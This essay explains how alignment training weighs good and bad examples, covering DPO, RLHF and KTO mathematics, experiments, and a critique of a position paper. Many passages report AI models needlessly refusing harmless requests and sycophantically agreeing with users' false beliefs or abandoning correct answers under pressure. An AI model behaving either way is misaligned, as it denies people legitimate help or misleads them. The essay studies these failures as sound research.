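# Should alignment training learn more from bad examples than from good ones?

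## How models learn from good and bad answers, and what "more weight" means

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but will not reliably answer a question. Developers then train it further on examples of answers, in a stage called post-training. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes alignment as fitting a model's behavior to goals and limits that people have stated, and most of this is done in post-training.

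In post-training, a good example is an output that training makes more likely, and a bad example is one that training makes less likely. Whether bad examples should count for more is disputed, but some of the disagreement comes from using "count for more" in different senses. It can refer to a number in a formula or to where a company spends its annotation budget, and we can learn little about one from an experiment on the other.

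### One harmless question, four answers

Take a user who asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" Python is a programming language, a process is a running program, and "kill" is the ordinary technical word for stopping one. The question is harmless but sounds dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, and they set "kill a Python process" against "kill a person". A model might answer in any of these ways:

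| Kind of answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Helpful | Find the process number with `pgrep python`, then run `kill` followed by that number. |
| Wrong | Run `python --stop`. (Python has no such option.) |
| Needless refusal | "I can't help with killing or hurting anyone." |
| Harmful | A command that erases the user's disk, offered as the way to stop the program. |

Only the helpful answer is good. The others are bad to very different degrees, since the wrong one wastes a minute of the user's time and the harmful one destroys a disk, and labeling them all "bad" hides that difference. Test scores can also hide differences in quality. Röttger and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and they count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate. By that rule the helpful answer and the wrong one get the same score.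 That is reasonable for a test of over-caution, but a falling refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are good.

### Raising the probability of good answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the product of these probabilities along an answer is the probability of the whole answer. The usual notation is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ given question $x$. Suppose the model gives the helpful answer 40%, the needless refusal 30%, the wrong answer 20% and the harmful one 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it might write. (No single wording is ever that likely. Each figure stands for all the wordings of one kind of answer.)

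Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. For each example it minimizes the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is 0.92 when the helpful answer has a probability of 40% and 0.22 when it has 80%. SFT uses no bad examples, so the refusal becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts SFT, which works token by token toward one particular answer, with later preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds to avoid.

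Methods that train a model to make certain text less likely are older than ChatGPT. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary training to stop models from repeating themselves. The penalty lowers the probability of chosen tokens, mainly words already in the passage.

### Pairs, thumbs and rewards

Feedback often comes from an annotator who sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. That answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative, so the needless refusal is rejected when paired with the helpful answer but chosen when paired with the disk-erasing command. In the second case, training makes the refusal more likely. This is a problem in practice. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found a worrying amount of toxic text among the chosen answers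 in existing datasets.

Sometimes an answer counts as a "bad example" because of which model wrote it, and nobody compares it with the good one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 used 125,000 pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer.

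The other common form is a single label, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which needs no second answer for comparison but has its own distortions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

Reinforcement learning turns feedback into a score. In the process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In the recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made standard, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people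 like. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead, and the score is then called a verifiable reward. In both cases the examples are on-policy, meaning the model in training has just produced them, so reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. If the model never writes the helpful answer about Python, every example it gets on that question is a bad one.

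Developers combine these methods. OLMo 3 and an earlier open model, Tülu 3, went through SFT, then training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip the preference stage for reasoning and agent work. So when a model learns from bad examples, and what kind of labels they carry, depends on what the model is for.

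Chasing a learned reward without restraint goes wrong, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model, taken over answers the current model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences are penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without it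 the model in training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A term that holds the model near the reference model, or near good answers, is called an anchor, and anchors matter a great deal once bad examples get more weight.

### The DPO loss, term by term

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the question, the reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the best possible model divided by its probability under the reference model. They then assumed, with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The leftover term cancels in that difference. Write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's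 probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is how far the chosen answer has risen since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1, which is the model's implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer.

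Suppose the helpful answer is chosen and the needless refusal is rejected, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, both ratios equal 1, the gap is 0, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the helpful answer's probability from 40% to 60% and cuts the refusal's from 30% to 10%, the loss falls to 0.62. If the helpful answer's probability instead *drops* to 36% while the refusal's drops to 6%, the loss is also 0.62, because it depends only on the gap, which is the same in both cases. A drop in the preferred answer's probability during preference training is called likelihood displacement.

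DPO scales each pair's update by a factor that is large when the model ranks the two answers the wrong way round and small when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model can degenerate. Within each update, the push up on the chosen answer and the push down on the rejected one (the negative gradient) have the same coefficient, so standard DPO has no setting for giving bad examples more weight. A researcher who wants one has to add it. Whether the two sides contribute equally, even with equal coefficients, is an open question that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) set out to test in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

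### What "more" can mean

The most literal reading is a larger coefficient: the developer multiplies the loss on every bad example by two, say. Collecting twice as many bad examples has a similar effect. A single quantity covers both, the effective weight, which is the coefficient of one kind of example times the number of such examples. With 100 good examples, 1,000 bad ones and a coefficient of 1 on each, the ratio of good to bad is

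$$(1 \times 100) : (1 \times 1{,}000) = 1 : 10.$$

A coefficient of 10 on the good examples would bring the ratio back to 1:1. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to set the separate coefficients it gives desirable and undesirable answers. The ratio doesn't fully measure influence, because two thousand different bad answers cover more mistakes than one thousand that each count double, yet both give the same ratio.

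Effective weight can also shift unintentionally. In the data behind *CharacterFlywheel*, the ratio of positive to negative labels differed widely between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the label partly by recognizing the task rather than judging the answer. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI concluded that the changes in that update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

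In reinforcement learning, the balance between good and bad answers depends on how often the model succeeds. If it gets 200 of 1,000 sampled answers right, and right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the ratio of good to bad in total weight is 1:4. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual algorithms, PPO and GRPO, shift the rewards in each batch so that they average zero. The average here is −0.6. Subtracting it turns +1 into 1.6 and −1 into −0.4, so the totals are 200 × 1.6 = 320 and 800 × 0.4 = 320. The ratio is now 1:1, as it would be for any mixture of right and wrong answers. "Equal weights" can therefore mean equal coefficients or equal totals, and the two differ greatly on hard problems.

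"More" can also refer to human effort. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should ask annotators "what is wrong?" instead of "which is better?" because errors are easier to pin down than preferences. That argument concerns which data to collect, not how to set the coefficients in the loss. Effort and weighting can differ widely, as they do in the method of Duan and colleagues. People label only bad answers, but the loss still compares each one with several answers that the model wrote itself, which serve as the anchor.

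The extreme case is training on bad examples alone. Zhu and colleagues split the objective for verifiable rewards into a part that reinforces correct answers and a part that penalizes incorrect ones, then trained models on each part separately. The two parts share a goal, because the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer add up to one, but they update the model differently. Each update uses a small sample of answers (eight per problem in their experiments), and raising the probability of a few particular answers is a different operation from lowering the probability of a few others.

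Even training on "bad examples alone" can mean different things. Zhu and colleagues penalized mistakes the model had just made. Duan and colleagues considered removing the chosen answers from DPO and keeping only a fixed set of human-labeled bad ones. The remaining loss falls as the bad answers become less likely, but it has no term for what the model should write instead. Duan and colleagues warn that training this way destroys the model's usefulness.

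### Refusals, and bad answers as training text

For the purposes of weighting, a demonstration of refusing a harmful request is a good example, because training makes the refusal more likely. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) turned questions such as "How do I break into a house?" into instructions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these into 20,000 ordinary instructions and ran SFT on the whole set, which made every response in it more likely. The models became safer, but with too many refusals in the mix they also began to turn down harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, so over-caution can arise even when every example is good.

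Penalizing a bad example can also make the model less cautious, as it does when an annotator has labeled the needless refusal about the Python process as bad. How doubling the weight on bad examples affects caution therefore depends on which answers annotators label as bad. The model will probably refuse more if most of the bad examples are harmful answers, and less if most are needless refusals.

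Penalizing a bad answer also differs from imitating it. A model learns to recommend the disk-erasing command if the command is in an SFT dataset, but learns to avoid it if the same text is on the rejected side of a pair, because the update has the opposite sign. A developer may well want the model to have seen bad answers. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, without making them itself.

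A model can be trained to imitate bad answers and still behave well. In conditional SFT, one of the methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues compared, the developer puts a quality marker before each answer and trains the model to imitate good and bad answers alike. When the model is used, the developer supplies the marker for good answers. The model therefore learns from the bad answers without being trained to make them less likely.

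## The case for giving bad examples more weight

Cheng makes the fullest argument for learning mainly from bad answers in a position paper published in March 2026. Cheng tries to explain why several methods that penalize bad answers work as well as they do, but reports no new experiments.

The argument is roughly that people can reliably say what is wrong with an answer, but what makes one answer better than another depends on too many things for any set of labels to capture. On this view, each error a model learns to avoid permanently narrows what it can say, and acceptable answers remain once the errors are gone because pretraining has already taught the model to write them. Proponents also argue that the usual alternative, asking people which of two answers they prefer, teaches models to agree with the user.

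Justifying a larger coefficient on bad examples, and not just a choice of labels, requires the further argument that some bad answers do far more damage than any good answer can make up for.

### Errors are easier to pin down than quality

Suppose an annotator has to choose the better of two explanations of inflation. The right choice depends on the reader. A schoolchild needs a story about the price of bread, which an economist would find tedious. The reader's knowledge also changes how long the explanation should be and what counts as clear. Cheng calls such preferences "continuously coupled", meaning that the best setting of each quality depends on all the others. A label that records only "A beats B" loses most of that judgment, and Cheng argues that collecting more labels won't recover it.

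Errors look easier to work with. For example, "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false for every reader. According to Cheng, an error is either present or absent, it remains an error when the context changes, and an annotator can judge it separately from other errors and without knowing the ideal answer.

This argument is convincing for false facts, self-contradictions and broken formats, but much less so for harm. Cheng's list of prohibited behaviors includes revealing private information. Giving someone's home address to a stranger does that, but adding it to a letter at the owner's request is useful. The lethal dose of a common painkiller is routine knowledge for a nurse but dangerous information for someone in despair. To label such answers, an annotator needs to know who is asking and why, so judging harm depends on context in the same way that Cheng finds judging "better" does.

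Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one black swan refutes "all swans are white", a claim that no number of white swans can prove. But this asymmetry is about universal claims, and "this answer is harmful" and "this answer is fine" are both verdicts on a single case, either of which can be easy or hard to establish. The asymmetry does apply to "this model never gives harmful answers", which one harmful answer refutes. That is a good reason to search hard for failures when testing a model, but it is little help in deciding how to weight training examples.

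Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing negative and positive standards directly. In *C3AI*, they had a language model choose between two answers according to a written principle, then checked whether its choice matched the one in datasets of human preferences. They tested 185 principles and used 1,800 conversations. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positively worded principles ("most reliable") as for negatively worded ones ("least aggressive"), the opposite of what Cheng would expect.

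They then trained a model on 58 principles, and the negative ones tended to do better. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the baseline's 63% of the time on a principle against aggression, but only 25% of the time on one about putting humanity first. However, the lowest score, 23%, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The positive principles were also vaguer, so being concrete may matter more than being negative.

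### What a list of prohibitions leaves behind

Cheng's second premise has a simple mathematical core. Let $F_n$ be the set of answers that break none of the first $n$ prohibitions. Adding another prohibition can only remove answers, so

$$F_{n+1} \subseteq F_n.$$

Comparisons lack this property, since people may prefer A to B in one conversation and B to A in the next. Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions, any remaining answer will be roughly acceptable.

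That doesn't follow, because the answers left as the set shrinks can be the wrong ones. Cheng's examples are bans on generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts, and a blank reply obeys all four. Similarly, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that always answers "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. They had already seen a milder version of this problem in an earlier assistant. Crowdworkers labeling its training data rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant then refused many controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of a conversation.

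Adding "do not refuse harmless requests" to the list rules out the blank reply, but it also creates the conflict that Cheng says prohibitions don't have. A worried parent and a would-be poisoner could both ask, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" Answering risks breaking the ban on helping with harm, and refusing risks breaking the ban on needless refusal. If a developer enforces both strictly, the model has no acceptable response. Kyrychenko and colleagues consider conflicts between principles inevitable in any constitution.

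Penalizing an answer in training lowers its probability but doesn't eliminate it, and a later update can raise the probability again. Even a plain instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested models on 2,500 prompts that forbade a particular word, and in 27% of the failures the instruction had raised the word's probability. The study tested prompting, not training with penalties, so its result is only a reason not to assume that a prohibition always works as intended.

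Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone are "inherently positive" and may be hard to specify through prohibitions. Cheng therefore proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for everything else. The proposal is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that prohibitions alone converge on acceptable answers.

### Relying on what pretraining supplies

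Under the third premise, a model could improve without seeing a good answer because pretraining has given it a sense of which answers are plausible. When training makes a wrong answer less likely, Cheng expects the probability to move to other plausible answers, more and more of which are right. The main evidence comes from mathematics, where Zhu and colleagues penalized wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones.

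This is reasonable where the pretrained model already gets many answers right, but it fails where the model already has the fault developers want to remove, which may be true of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families, some from before any post-training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the line moved probability toward the named option.

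Every pretrained model moved toward a user's mistaken guess, and moved further when the guess came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of mistakes. Much of this effect came from simply mentioning an answer, because "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Still, removing what post-training adds would not leave a model that ignores such guesses.

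### Sycophancy as an argument against preferences

Cheng's strongest empirical point is that preference data rewards models for telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer beforehand, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

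"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression fitted to these comparisons correctly predicted which answer people had chosen in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

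The preference model (a reward model) used to train Claude 2 favored sycophancy more strongly. Sharma and colleagues gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a sycophantic answer and a truthful one. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the truthful answer usually won, although the sycophantic one still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Many of the bare corrections therefore probably scored lower because they lacked an explanation. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

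Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a bias into behavior. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best possible model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, and let $m_A$ and $m_C$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreeing is

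$$p' = \frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

which is larger than $p$ exactly when $m_A$ is larger than $m_C$. Say the model agrees 20% of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then raises agreement to 40%. If the corrections score one point more, agreement falls to 8%.

To test whether real reward models favor sycophancy, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question from a mistaken user and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Preference training therefore amplifies the reward model's existing bias and doesn't inherently favor flattery, but on a large minority of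 prompts that bias is toward sycophancy.

Cheng maintains that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug" of preference training, because agreement is a simple feature that survives when annotators reduce their judgment to a comparison. Shapira and colleagues derive a fix, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is $\beta \log(m_A/m_C)$, or one point in the example above. They have not trained a model this way, and the method needs a detector that can recognize even implied agreement. But the penalty is a prohibition added to a reward learned from preferences, so it fits Cheng's division of labor quite well, even though it contradicts the claim that the problem has no fix.

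It's also unclear whether sycophancy comes from preferences. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained version gave in more often. In Tülu 3, the version trained only with SFT gave in most often, and DPO then reduced the problem. Cheng could fairly count that as evidence for bad examples, since DPO uses them and SFT doesn't. In OLMo 2, however, the tendency grew at every stage.

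OLMo 3 is harder to fit into Cheng's account. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO made the model give up correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%. Yet only about 6% of either the chosen or the rejected answers agreed with the user, so the data didn't visibly reward agreement. The difference was in the models that wrote the answers. The larger model, which wrote the chosen answers in half the data, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller model that wrote the rejected answers.

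SFT on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that use both good and bad examples matched or exceeded DPO's increase. Swapping the labels on the pairs from those two models reduced the sycophancy rate to 0.6%. With the original labels, the bad examples made sycophancy worse, presumably because they came from a model that rarely gave in and training pushed the model away from its habits.

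### Cheng's reading of Constitutional AI and KTO

Cheng offers Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a template. In this method, a language model judges answers against a short list of written principles called a constitution. Cheng describes the constitution as mainly a list of things not to do and credits its success to that.

Constitutional AI, the procedure of Bai and colleagues, begins with the question Cheng wants asked. A model writes an answer to a harmful request, criticizes it ("identify specific ways" in which it is harmful) and then rewrites it. The revisions were more harmless with the critique than without it. But the developers then run SFT on the rewritten answers, which are good examples. In the next stage, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and the developers mix these choices with human preferences about helpfulness to train a preference model.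 The model that writes the first answers has also already had RLHF for helpfulness. Constitutional AI is therefore evidence that asking what is wrong can produce better good examples and better comparisons, which is very different from training on prohibitions.

A constitution also doesn't have to be negative. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes one that told the judging model to prefer answers that benefit humanity. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary, a few such principles were enough to produce relatively harmless assistants. Cheng also says that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, citing Sharma and colleagues, but their results don't show this. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 was the most robust when users suggested answers.

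Cheng also takes KTO as support for weighting losses above gains, because its form comes from a theory of human loss aversion. But Ethayarajh and colleagues set the coefficients for good and bad examples to 1 by default, and recommend giving good examples an effective weight 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, though more weight on bad examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

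### One catastrophe against many dull answers

That exception points to the best reason for a larger coefficient. A dull answer wastes a little of the reader's time, but an answer that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen could kill thousands of people, and no number of slightly livelier answers would make up for that. Extra weight accounts for this difference in harm, which an ordinary training loss does not reflect. The loss averages over examples, so a catastrophic answer counts no more than a clumsy one, and catastrophic answers are rare enough to be a tiny part of the total.

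Anthropic reasons similarly about rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of how its models should behave, that humanity can get some things about the transition to powerful AI wrong but must avoid irrecoverable mistakes. They consider firm rules most useful where errors would be very serious, and they keep a small set of absolute prohibitions but generally favor judgment elsewhere. They also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and treat the risks of excessive caution as just as real as the risks of harm.

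The argument from stakes therefore supports giving heavy weight to a few severe errors, but not to the made-up `--stop` option for Python.

Ordinary comparisons already carry some of this information. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the learned reward depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer one kind of answer to another, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many slight ones. Suppose people prefer the flattering answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs, and the correction 99 to 1 in a tenth. The first nine pairs contribute about 0.41 each, or 3.6 in total, and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the learned reward favors correction on average. But log-odds measure how strongly annotators agree with one another, not how much damage an answer does. A rude answer and a lethal one might both lose 99 times out of 100. Information about severity has to come from another source, such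 as a separate rating or a weight that the developer sets.

### Predictions that nobody has properly tested

Cheng predicts that more capable models will differ from weaker ones mainly in what they leave out. Their answers should be shorter and contain more distinct claims per token, and they should agree less often with users who are plainly wrong. Cheng proposes measuring all three on a standard set of questions, but offers only informal impressions, such as that Anthropic's larger Opus models tend to write more concisely than its Sonnet models.

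Nobody appears to have run this benchmark. Existing results on sycophancy mostly go against the third prediction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the larger and more capable of ten post-trained models often gave in more. However, GPT-4 was relatively robust in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, which is evidence for the prediction.

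Even if all three predictions came true, they would be weak evidence about how to weight examples, because a developer can also get short, dense answers by training on good examples that are short and dense. A better test would be to show the same answers to two groups of annotators, ask one group what is wrong with each answer and the other which answer is better, and train a separate copy of the same model on each group's labels.

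## The case for good examples first, and for letting the cost of errors decide

Nobody has run that comparison of annotators, but Pan and colleagues ran a related experiment. They varied the quality of one answer in each DPO preference pair while holding the other fixed. Improving the chosen answers helped a lot, while changing the rejected answers mattered much less. They conclude that the good examples largely determine how well DPO works, which is close to the reverse of Cheng's view.

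Older research on classifiers suggests weighting good and bad examples by how much harm each kind of error does and how often the situations that lead to it arise, rather than always favoring good examples or bad ones.

### An answer that nobody supplied

Suppose the best reply to the Python question is the command `pkill python`, and that it appears in none of the developer's pairs. Pan and colleagues prove that a step of DPO then does not change its probability. If the command does appear, its probability rises when it wins comparisons more often than the model predicts, and falls when it wins less often. The coverage argument is therefore that a dataset of refusals and wrong commands does not directly raise the probability of the command the user needs, however carefully people have labeled it.

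Pan and colleagues also work out where DPO ends up if training runs to completion. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of answer $y$ among the chosen answers to question $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ its share among the rejected ones. Assuming that the two sides of each pair are independent samples, the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

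To see why, take two answers, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pairs in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's implied odds of preferring $a$ equal the ratio of those frequencies. Solving for the probabilities gives the formula, which holds whether or not human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

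The formula explains why swapping the rejected answers often changes little. Here are two invented datasets for the Python question, with the same chosen answers but very different rejected ones:

| Answer | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected, dataset 1 | Rejected, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 40% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong | 20% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Needless refusal | 30% | 1% | 70% | 10% |
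| Harmful | 1% | 1% | 10% | 70% |

The helpful answer has a ratio of chosen to rejected of 9 in both datasets. With $\beta = 1$, and ignoring everything else the model might write, the helpful answer's probability ends up at 95.6% with the first dataset and 95.0% with the second. The datasets differ only on answers that annotators hardly ever chose, and those answers end up with almost no probability in either case.

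Even a very small probability can matter, though. The harmful command's probability ends up at about 1 in 3,800 with the first dataset and 1 in 26,500 with the second. A benchmark that averages over ordinary answers would not show that sevenfold difference, but a developer worried about erased disks would want to know about it.

### Varying one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and model answers, and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. They kept the coefficients on the two sides of the DPO loss equal throughout. In the results below, AlpacaEval 2 is a length-adjusted win rate against a baseline model, judged by a language model. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

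| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected answers from high to worst quality raised it by only 2.9 points, although their average reward changed more (5.3 points on the reward model's scale, compared with 4.0 for the chosen answers). Neither change had much effect on mathematics performance.

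When Pan and colleagues train on UltraFeedback, scores fall slightly at every step as the rejected answers get better on three of their five benchmarks: AlpacaEval, a test of exam knowledge and a test of following instructions. They report no steady trend, and the pattern doesn't appear in a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts. So the effect of the rejected answers looks small, but probably not zero.

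The lower half of the table is also confounded, because improving the chosen answer widens the gap between it and the rejected one. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

In a last comparison, they kept the best answers as the chosen side and had the model generate the rejected side during training. This scored nearly the same as plain SFT on the chosen answers, at 37.6 against 35.8 on AlpacaEval. The results are close because, when training lowers the probability of everything the model writes in proportion to how often it writes it, the changes cancel on average, since the probabilities must still add up to one. For small $\beta$, the remaining effect of the rejected answers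 is similar to a KL penalty, so the "bad examples" here mostly keep the model close to the reference model.

That cancellation depends on rejecting an unfiltered sample of the model's answers, good and bad alike. In Zhu and colleagues' work on mathematics, a program picks out only the wrong answers, so the cancellation doesn't happen. It is therefore no argument against penalizing mistakes that have been verified.

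### Dropping pairs with a poor chosen answer

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues had already turned a similar idea into a method in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Before each pass through the data, the model writes its own answer to every prompt. If a reward model scores that answer above the dataset's chosen answer, the method discards the pair.

They reason that labeling a poor answer as chosen does more damage than labeling a good answer as rejected. If a good answer is rejected by mistake, the model still has many other good answers to give. But training on a poor chosen answer raises its probability and lowers that of other answers, including better ones.

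Morimura and colleagues also estimate how far DPO moves each answer's probability. A small update changes an answer's probability by roughly that probability times the change in its logarithm. If DPO moves the two logarithms by similar amounts in opposite directions, and the chosen answer is three times as likely as the rejected one, the chosen answer's probability moves about three times as far. This assumes that the gradients for the two answers are about equally large and point in unrelated directions. Morimura and colleagues call these assumptions strong, but found that they roughly held for 120 pairs of GPT-2 outputs from a single prompt.

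The filter outperformed ordinary DPO in their tests. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a mix of answers, a quarter from Anthropic's original dataset and the rest from the model itself. A GPT-4o judge preferred the model trained with the filter to the starting model 62.8% of the time for helpfulness, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO. For harmlessness, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

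But discarding a pair removes both the chosen and the rejected answer, and the method doesn't take the rejected answer's quality into account. The experiment is good evidence for removing bad pairs, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the chosen answers alone.

### Is there really a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues say that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the model can get, so a developer with only mediocre good examples should expect a mediocre model. There are two problems with this.

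The first is that the coverage proof treats each answer as a separate entry in a table, whose value can change without affecting the others, but neural networks don't store answers that way. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves much the same theorem and then tests it on a real model with one pair and one training step. As predicted, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly moved. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. So a model that learns from `kill` followed by a process number may well become more likely to suggest `pkill` too.

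This spillover isn't always helpful. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to similar answers affecting one another's likelihood.

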